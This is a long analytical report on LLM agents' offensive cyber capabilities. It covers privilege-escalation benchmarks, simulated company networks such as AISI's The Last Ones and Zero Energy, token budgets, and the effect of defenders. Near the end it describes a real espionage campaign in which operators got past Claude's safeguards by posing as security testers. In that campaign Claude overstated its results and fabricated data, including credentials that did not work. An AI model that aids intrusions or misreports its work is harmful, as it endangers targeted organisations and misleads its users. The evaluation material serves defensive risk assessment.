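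The human tester was a professional with seven years of experience who spent roughly five minutes on each machine. Without hints, this tester failed on both machines where a simple guess at root's password would have worked. One of the nine successes is doubtful because the tester recognised the password from an earlier machine. GPT-4-turbo with short notes therefore did about as well as a professional working quickly, at least on these 12 machines.

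A more specific instruction can make a switch much easier. Happe and colleagues describe AutoAttacker, a 2024 system tested on 14 tasks that an intruder might carry out after breaking in. At least one involves using a stolen hash to log in to another machine. GPT-4 completed all 14, GPT-3.5 three, and the Llama 2 models none. But in the example printed in the AutoAttacker paper, the task statement names the method, so GPT-4 had to carry out the switch but didn't have to work out that it was possible.

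### The same machines in 2026

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) returned to the 12 machines, mostly to find out why small models did so badly. They tested models from 2024, gave each one three runs of up to 40 rounds per machine, and counted a machine as solved if any run succeeded.

GPT-4o solved five machines, or eight with hints. Llama3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which can run on a single consumer graphics card, each solved one. Both solved eight when they had both hints and a set of aids that included reference material, a checklist and a prompt to analyse each output. Llama3.1 70B went from two to ten. For the two small models, hints alone or aids alone made little difference. Qwen2.5 7B several times found the part of the system the hint pointed to, but never turned the hint into a useful command.

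The small models made some of the same mistakes as the agents in the joint exercise, such as calling tools that didn't exist and repeating commands. They also wrote overcomplicated commands that didn't work and ignored outputs that contained what they needed. Probst and colleagues conclude that these models struggled mainly with finding the flaw, and less with exploiting it.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on the same 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each. A run succeeded only if the agent read a flag that belonged to root. A round here was one model response, which could include several tool calls.

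| Model | Runs that reached root within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B (trained for this task) | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (thinking enabled) | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 runs, so this benchmark can no longer measure progress among the strongest models unless evaluators allow fewer rounds. Claude reached root within five rounds in only 66.7% of runs. DeepSeek V3.2 was slower but mostly needed more rounds, since its success rate rose from 52.5% at 20 rounds to 92.5% at 60.

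Some of the improvement since GPT-4-turbo may have come from descriptions of the solutions in newer models' training data, because the original machines have been public for years. Normann and colleagues kept the benchmark's details out of the data they used to train PrivEsc-LLM 4B, but they could not control what Claude was trained on.

PrivEsc-LLM 4B is a version of Qwen3 4B that Normann and colleagues trained on similar flaws. With a limit of five rounds, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, more than Claude. With 20 rounds, all eight of its failures were on a machine where a user can gain root through their access to containers (isolated environments that run on the same system). They deliberately left this kind of flaw out of its training. The agent recognised the opportunity and usually became root inside a container, but it gained root on the machine itself in only two of ten runs. Gemma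 4 31B, without this special training, succeeded in all ten. An agent can therefore have a high average success rate and still rarely succeed on one type of flaw.

Prompt wording also mattered, at least for a small untrained model. In a separate set of runs, Qwen3 4B reached root 42.1% of the time with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one.

### From one link to a chain

A low score on a single link predicts a low success rate for chains that need it. If an agent manages a particular switch only half the time from a good starting point, a chain that depends on that switch can't succeed much more than half the time, unless the agent can retry or find another route.

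A high score is less informative, because even 120 successes in 120 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 97%. At that rate, an agent would fail a chain of 32 such links more often than it completed one. The same caution applies to AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, which a later section covers.

Single-machine tests also make it much easier to choose what to try next. Each hackingBuddyGPT machine has a flaw to find, and nothing the agent learns on one is needed on another. On a company network, an agent might spend hours on a machine that leads nowhere, or collect a dozen passwords and have to work out where each one is valid.

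In netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe calls enterprise networks "a different beast entirely" from single machines. He also considers consistency one of the most important open problems, since an agent that succeeds in one run out of ten is of little use to a professional tester. Most of the older single-machine results don't measure consistency, because they come from one run per machine or count only the best of three.

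## How far do agents get across weakly defended networks?

In early 2025, an agent that took over an account on a practice network without human help was new enough to be the subject of a paper. By the summer of 2026, the strongest agents could sometimes chain steps across a whole simulated company network and steal data from a protected database. They still failed often, and their success rates depended heavily on the network's design and how many tokens they could use.

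All the networks in this section have weaknesses that an agent can exploit, and in most of them nobody tries to stop it. The evaluators usually start the agent inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet. Penetration testers call this an assumed breach. They assume an attacker will get in sooner or later, so they prefer to spend their time finding out what could happen next.

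### The 2025 prototype

Happe and Cito tested their 2025 prototype on the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately vulnerable practice network published by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and machines on a company network, is very common in large organisations and a frequent target of ransomware gangs. In an assumed-breach test of such a network, testers usually aim to take over the top administrator's account. Human testers try to find as many weaknesses as they can along the way, but they can reach some only by chaining others together.

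The prototype divides this work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps the task tree and chooses the next task. The executor runs commands on a Linux machine connected to the network, checks the results and reports back. The planner then adds the findings to the tree and chooses again. Only the scenario description and the selection of tools are specific to hacking, so Happe and Cito suggest that the same design could handle unrelated long tasks.

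For a credential chain, the main advantage of this design is that a password in the task tree remains available after the executor moves on. The disadvantage is an extra handover from the executor to the planner. If the executor reports a password but not the account it belongs to, the planner has to guess or repeat the work.

In one run from January 2025, the prototype combined two attacks to take over a user account. It first obtained data from the directory for checking password guesses, then used that data to crack the password offline. Ordinary scanners rarely use the output of one step in the next.

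Taking over one user account is far short of controlling the network. The prototype mostly covered reconnaissance, discovery and credential access, and Happe and Cito describe its lateral movement as "initial explorations". They call their work the first demonstration of a fully autonomous LLM system that can compromise accounts in a "real-life testbed". GOAD is realistic in some ways, since timing and chance affect what an attacker sees, but it is a public practice network, so a model's training data could have included descriptions of its weaknesses. The section on planning and execution compares the scores of newer systems that have also attempted GOAD.

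GOAD has no single correct sequence of steps, so a natural way to measure progress is to count the accounts an agent takes over. This works well when the aim is to find many weaknesses, but it is less useful for judging how close an agent came to a particular goal, because taking over ten ordinary accounts may bring it no closer than taking over one.

### Choosing between branches

On a real network, an agent with a new password has to decide where to use it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* focuses on decisions like this. Irregular bases the scenarios on attack trees, which are diagrams that show the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before each step. One branch might require a database password and another access to a particular machine.

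Irregular derives the trees from real incidents and then builds new networks around them, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution. It tests models at three levels. A task covers a single skill, and a path covers a sequence of steps along one branch. A campaign is a full simulated attack in which the agent must choose among several routes and recover if its choice turns out badly. In some scenarios, the agent has to extract login details from recordings of simulated meetings. In others, it deals with simulated employees who vary in how alert they are to manipulation.

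The benchmark records wrong branches, plans that lead nowhere, and "impossible state transitions". An agent would make one of these transitions if, for example, it continued as though it had logged in to a machine that had rejected its password. Irregular admits that its measurement of how errors build up over a long run is still coarse.

Irregular also claims that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to chain them. This is plausible, but its description of the benchmark gives no model scores as evidence. The scenarios are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

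### Eight networks and 156 machines

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) publishes both its networks and its results. The benchmark has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, or about 20 per network. The agent gets an entry point and tries to take over more machines. It can't reach most of them directly, so it has to use one machine as a route to the next, and some services have no weakness. The tasks involve reusing credentials, gaining more privileges and moving between machines. Some networks also have defences, such as antivirus software and decoy machines, which make the benchmark somewhat harder than an undefended one.

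A separate part of the benchmark tests the initial break-in, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In both parts, the amount of help in the prompt can vary. For the internal networks, the least detailed prompt gives only the address of the entry point. The next adds a map of the network, and the most detailed also names specific software flaws and gives hints.

Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model together with its scaffold, using the same prompts and step limits. GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, did best on both parts.

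| GPT-5.5 with Codex | Main result | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on web applications but raised it by less than half on internal networks. This may be because finding the flaw is most of the work on a website, whereas on a network the agent must also reach the right machine with the right privileges. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hints for the two parts contain different kinds of information. Even with a good deal of help, the best system failed more than half of the internal tasks.

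Liu and colleagues plot these results as "Pass@3 (Avg.)", which could mislead a reader because they seem to be averages over three runs, with the best result plotted separately. Pass@3 as defined earlier requires only one success in three runs, so it would probably give higher scores. Liu and colleagues also found that the systems performed inconsistently across repeated runs and often failed chains of several steps. They conclude that current systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end.

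Agents can do much better on networks with weaker security. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over two simulated networks when nobody opposed it, partly by using credentials it found along the way. One network modelled a technology company with about 20 machines in seven segments. Some of its devices still had their default passwords, and several services shared passwords. Its central directory stored passwords in a form that could be decrypted, so an attacker with enough access could read them without cracking any hashes. Both networks also contained malware and other traces of an earlier break-in. The agent's success owed much to these conditions, so it isn't directly comparable to the 31.7% above.

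### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones tests agents on one long chain of steps and records exactly how far each run gets. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, separate parts of the network with limited access between them. The agent starts with access to the network but no credentials, and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

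The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists credential theft among the steps, along with lateral movement, where an agent can often use what it has stolen. Other steps, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), need quite different skills. The mean number of steps completed doesn't give a separate success rate for the credential steps. An agent that is good with passwords could get stuck at a reverse-engineering step and never reach the credentials beyond it.

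AISI's scaffold is simpler than Happe and Cito's. It has no separate planner. One model works in the basic loop with a set of security tools and summarises older text when necessary. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole attack but receives no confirmation of the steps in between, so it has to detect early mistakes from the network's responses.

Several models have now attempted the range with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

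| Model | Results published | Complete runs | Mean steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5, later report | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
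| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | about half |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes from the April results that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. The range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent could try a stolen password on every machine it found without anyone noticing.

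There is no official explanation for why GPT-5.5's two results differ. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 of 10 runs, from AISI's first evaluation of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10 and doesn't mention the earlier figure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a curve in AISI's later chart as "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the second result may belong to a different version of the model, or AISI may have run the same version again. A difference of one run in ten could easily be chance, so it matters little for judging the model's ability.

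AISI does explain Mythos Preview's rise from three complete runs to six. Anthropic had supplied a newer version of the model, and AISI notes that capabilities can jump noticeably without a new model release. The two results on The Last Ones are too close to prove an improvement on their own, but the newer version also completed AISI's second range, which the first version had failed to complete.

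Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also made progress on the range. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range in one of ten runs, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That result came roughly three months after AISI published the first completions by Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on this range.

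### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to solve it. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview could complete it. Both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so their failures are little evidence of whether they could have attacked the equipment itself. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

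The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. As a rough estimate from the simple formula in the section on scoring, an agent would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step to complete 32 steps 60% of the time, but only about 84% to complete seven steps 30% of the time. The average step in Cooling Tower therefore seems to have been much harder for the newer Mythos Preview than the average step in the 32-step range, although these rates are very uncertain with only ten attempts on each range.

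Designers also have some freedom in what they count as a step. One might count finding a password, reading it and logging in with it as three steps, and another as one. A mean of 16 steps on The Last Ones can therefore be compared with other results on that range, but not directly with step counts from other ranges.

### Half the steps or half the runs

Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average, but none of its ten runs reached the end. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 also got about halfway on average, and it finished once. Average steps don't reflect this difference in completions. But Opus 4.6 might have been unlucky, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

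GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs, and GPT-5.5 finished two of ten in its first evaluation. If GPT-5.5's average is accurate, its eight incomplete runs must have averaged about 19.5 steps, compared with about 18 for Mythos Preview's seven. Neither difference means much with so few runs.

Fast early progress can also be a poor guide to how far a model will get. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model that AISI compared, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Someone who tested only the first quarter of the chain might have ranked it among the strongest models on the range. AISI notes that the progress curves alone can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

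A completion rate of zero also doesn't rule out real harm, because an intruder on a real network who has stolen several employees' credentials can do serious damage without reaching the protected database. A defender therefore has reason to look at the mean as well, and preferably at the milestone where each run ended.

### What more tokens buy

The token budget strongly affects both scores. AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have had a completion rate of zero with a limit of 10 million.

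Much of each token budget goes to text the model has already read. The budget counts everything the model reads and writes, so the transcript so far is counted again on every turn. If that transcript averages 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows only about a thousand turns. On a 32-step chain, that is around 30 turns per step, including those used on failed approaches.

Part of the reason for the high threshold is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared how long tasks take skilled humans with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them, using its own short hacking tasks and software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly

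tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1

A task that takes a person 20 times as long therefore needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a 20-hour task should need tens of millions, which fits the 30-million threshold on The Last Ones. The match is rough, and AISI derived the relationship between task length and tokens from separate tasks, not from its ranges. But the relationship shows why a fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest chains first.

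It also matters whether an agent uses its tokens in one long run or several short ones, because retrying from the beginning helps only if each attempt is long enough to succeed. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, but on The Last Ones none of the ten would have reached the end.

AISI had already found that larger token budgets improve success on its short hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its study with Irregular, reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones. Until late 2025, many models stopped making progress fairly early because they lost track of where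 they were, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost.

In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on the range, including the newer version of Mythos Preview, with five runs each. They measured how fast each model was still improving at the limit:

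g = [y(100 million) − y(50 million)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the average percentage of steps completed at a given number of tokens, and g is how much y rises with each tenfold increase in tokens. A model counted as still improving if g was at least one percentage point. By this measure, three of the five models were still improving at the limit.

This is a very low bar. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model needs to gain only 0.3 percentage points between 50 and 100 million tokens. Five runs of 32 steps make 160 steps, so one extra step in one run is enough, adding about 0.6 points. Three models were still improving by this measure, but that doesn't establish that a larger budget would help them much. A plateau is more informative, because it means none of the five runs gained a single step in the second half of the budget.

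Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, and the newer Mythos Preview reached a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but short of the maximum. Its plateau is partly expected, because it often finished and completed runs can't add steps. However, at least one run remained incomplete, and more tokens didn't help it progress further. The token budget no longer seems to be the main obstacle for this version of the model, at least with AISI's simple scaffold.

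How models compare also depends on the token budget, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. On short hacking tasks, AISI estimates that raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to about 4 hours. Testing every model with the same small budget may therefore hide most of the difference between them.

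Cost limits some evaluators, but it would probably limit a determined attacker less. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another model that anyone can download. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5.

Irregular has proposed a more useful figure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A rough estimate for Mythos Preview can be based on The Decoder's report that, according to Anthropic, the model could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, a full-length run would cost about $425 and ten runs about $4,250. If three of the ten runs succeeded, each complete attack would cost around $1,400, and if six did, around $700. Runs that finish early would lower these figures.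 Even the higher estimate is only about $70 for each of the 20 hours that AISI thinks a human expert would need.

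## Do the results hold against hardened and defended networks?

An agent that takes over a network full of planted weaknesses might fail on one that is hardened or actively defended. Hardening removes the easy links, for example by limiting what accounts can do and separating parts of the network, so there may be no complete chain left to find. Active defence adds people or programs that look for intruders and respond, so a password that worked an hour ago may stop working. In December 2026, AISI reported that two models had repeatedly broken through a hardened network in a test, though nobody was defending it at the time.

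### A network with no planned way in

AISI's range Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their systems, helped review the design.

According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management and research. A forest is a self-contained directory with its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. It also has endpoint protection, which watches individual machines for suspicious activity and can block it.

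Zero Energy has no built-in attack chain, unlike The Last Ones, whose designers included one and so knew a solution existed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find an attack path by themselves in a network whose security design was reviewed by experts. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another outlet's summary.

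The agent starts on a Linux machine with access to the network but no credentials for its accounts. It must recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain, the part of the directory that covers the research systems. It doesn't have to crack the hash.

This makes a good automatic check because the hash is far too long to guess. The agents also could not look up a solution, because the range was new and AISI disabled internet access. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

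The goal is still narrow, as AISI acknowledges. A run succeeds when the agent obtains the Administrator's hash, and the agent doesn't have to log in with it or steal any research. But ordinary accounts can't read that hash, so an agent that obtains it has normally gained very high privileges already. The final steps left out of the test are probably much easier than the ones before them.

### Every completed run

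AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July 2026, GPT-6 Astra from September and GPT-6.2 Astra from November.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate only slightly, to 92%.

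GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Every run succeeded, so failed attempts added nothing to the cost of a success. The median cost of $168 is well below the rough estimate of $700 to $1,400 for each complete attack by Mythos Preview on the easier range.

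Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a rate as low as about 72%. Even these lower rates are high for a long task.

AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian* that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but that progress still exceeded them.

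The agents received the objective but no hints. AISI describes them as treating the attack much like a research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They built tools they lacked and repaired ones that didn't work. They drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

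Chaining is harder on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones. A designer placed every link in The Last Ones, so an agent that searches thoroughly enough will find the next one. On Zero Energy, the agents had to work out whether a link was possible at all, and sometimes had to create the means of using it.

The success rate rose from zero to 100% in two months of model releases, but we can't tell from this which ability improved. GPT-5.6 Sol might have lacked one essential skill, or it might have been slightly less reliable at every step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides weak evidence for the second explanation. On Irregular's single-skill challenges in network attack, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On those in finding and exploiting software flaws, they averaged 100% and 85%. Gaps of this size can compound into a large difference over a long chain, although Irregular's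 challenges are not the same as the steps in Zero Energy.

### A head start inside the network

The most serious caveat is that AISI had misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agents send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the machines that run the central directories directly from their starting point. AISI had intended them to take over machines on the outer edge first and work inwards.

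This weakens the claim about chaining because it removes the first steps of the chain. An agent that takes over an outer machine must usually keep that access working and send its later traffic through it, and it has to remember which machines it can reach from where. With the router error, the agents could skip much of this. The results therefore can't show how often the Astra models would have completed the longer chain that AISI intended.

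The error gave the agents access but no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of the starting point as "a position of assumed compromise", which is how many professional tests begin. The agents still had to get from no credentials to the most protected account in the research domain. If GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access, its failures also show that this access was not enough to succeed.

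The router error makes it harder to call the network "hardened". Experts reviewed the design, but the agents attacked the network as AISI had built it, with an error that AISI's own checks had missed. Real companies make such mistakes too, so the result may be a fair test of a well-designed network with one bad setting, but it is weaker evidence about a network that works as designed. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test agents from both outside and inside, which would help separate the two cases.

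### Protections that were missing

AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections called virtualization-based security, because they worked badly on a network of virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates some of the credentials in a machine's memory from the rest of the system, so that even an intruder with administrator rights can't reach them.

Because Zero Energy tests credential access, this caveat also applies to the attack chain itself. When an administrator logs in to a machine, an intruder there may be able to take the administrator's credentials from memory and use them elsewhere. Credential Guard makes this much harder. It doesn't protect the directory's own database of password hashes, so it would not have directly protected the final target if the agent took the hash from there, but it could have blocked a step leading to it. How much its absence matters depends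 on the routes the agents took, since Credential Guard would not have affected a run that never used credentials from memory.

The machines also had only the security patches that Microsoft and others released before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was more than two months behind and less hardened than an up-to-date one. An agent might have used a flaw that a newer patch would have fixed. The result would still show chaining, unless one old flaw led almost directly to the goal.

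The router error and the missing protections make it hard to say how the agents would do if AISI fixed everything at once. The Astra models succeeded so consistently that they could lose some runs and still have a high success rate. But if every successful run relied on the same weakness and there was no way around it, fixing that weakness could bring the rate down to zero.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a reason for caution. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two evaluators tested different systems and Zero Energy, with its router error and disabled protections, was not fully hardened in practice.

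The difference matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy closely resembles this definition. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are at the Critical level.

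### Safeguards, size and the cloud

The remaining caveats limit where the result applies, but they don't cast much doubt on whether the agents carried out a long chain.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the released version has tighter safeguards against high-risk requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Wider access requires extra vetting.

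Safeguards would offer less protection if an open-weight model became equally capable, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models with comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that open models lag the frontier by four to six months, down from six to ten months in its internal evaluations in 2025. But AISI warned in its earlier study of open models that the estimate doesn't predict whether they will match the more recent jumps in capability, starting with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's forecast is plausible, but it depends on open models matching those jumps.

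Zero Energy is also small, and all its systems are on the company's premises. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage at least some of their accounts, and an agent might find credentials there easier or harder to obtain. The range also lacks real users, who reuse passwords and fall for tricks, and real networks often include old machines. These would give an intruder more openings, but also more dead ends and more accounts to track. The range's small size may therefore have made the agents' record-keeping easier, even though its security made each step harder.

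Some of the test conditions probably limited the agents. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and it treats its findings as a minimum. A criminal could supply any of these, and would be less likely than AISI to target a clean, well-designed network.

### How the NCSC reads the result

Haigh responded to the test in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called it a significant step up but, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also said they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who monitor a network and respond to attacks.

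Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also points out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

This reading seems reasonable, because an agent that can get through Zero Energy without planted weaknesses should usually be able to exploit a network with shared passwords and unpatched machines, as long as it can get in and nobody stops it. The share of British companies this applies to is unknown, and the test can't be used to estimate it, because one simulated network is not a sample of those companies.

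Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Much of his advice would break credential chains early. For example, he recommended passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, and better protection for administrator accounts. He also urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but he thinks it has become more urgent.

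### When someone is watching

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI. The Astra models succeeded despite the protection, though they may have triggered alerts that nobody was there to act on. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

A defender can block an agent's next step in a credential chain and also undo steps it has already completed. Resetting a password makes the agent's copy useless, and disconnecting a machine can cut off everything the agent reached through it. The agent then has to notice that its information is out of date and find another route. On an undefended range, earlier findings usually stay valid for the whole run, so success there is weak evidence that the agent could keep its plan current while someone was changing the network.

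Speed matters much more with a defender as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security team has a fixed chance h of finding and removing the intruder in any given hour. The intruder's chance of lasting t hours is then

(1 − h)^t

With h at 5%, an agent would last long enough to complete GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run about 76% of the time, that model's median run 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's median run only 11% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection depends on what the agent does as well as how long it takes, and a faster agent may also set off more alarms. But the example shows that two agents with equal scores on an undefended range could perform very differently on a defended one.

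GPT-6 Astra's gains between July and September seem to have been mostly in skills other than avoiding detection. On Irregular's evasion challenges, it averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy. Averages on separate challenges don't translate directly into a success rate against a security team. An agent needs to avoid detection repeatedly during a long attack, which would lower its odds, but a team that is slow to respond may give it several chances.

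### Attacks outside tests

Real attackers choose their own targets and can step in when the agent gets stuck, so their attacks are important evidence of harm but a poor measure of what an agent can do alone.

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers use scaffolds that connect models to ordinary hacking tools. Some incidents caused downtime or compromised systems. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC found that the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without letting attackers do anything they couldn't do with ordinary tools.

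The activity the NCSC describes mostly involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in internet-connected systems. That could give an attacker a foothold, but it doesn't show an agent going on to chain credentials inside a network. The attack that disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 doesn't show this either. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not identified the tools or explained how the attackers used them.

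In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security company employees testing defences.

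Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Inside some real networks, that work included collecting credentials, testing which systems accepted them, and using them to reach further machines. These are the middle steps of a credential-access chain, and the model generation that performed them is now more than a year old.

The percentage can overstate the agent's autonomy, because it measures how much of the work the agent did, not who made the important choices. Humans selected the targets and made the final decisions about which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, including whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network. A person therefore decided whether to go from obtaining a credential to using it, a step where the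 agents in earlier single-machine tests often failed. These figures also come only from Anthropic, which could see what the operators asked Claude to do but not everything they did elsewhere.

Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

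On a range, an automatic check catches this kind of false claim at the end of the run, and the agent scores zero. In a real intrusion, the target system will also reject a password that doesn't work, but the agent has to try it and then accept that it failed.

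## Where do chains break?

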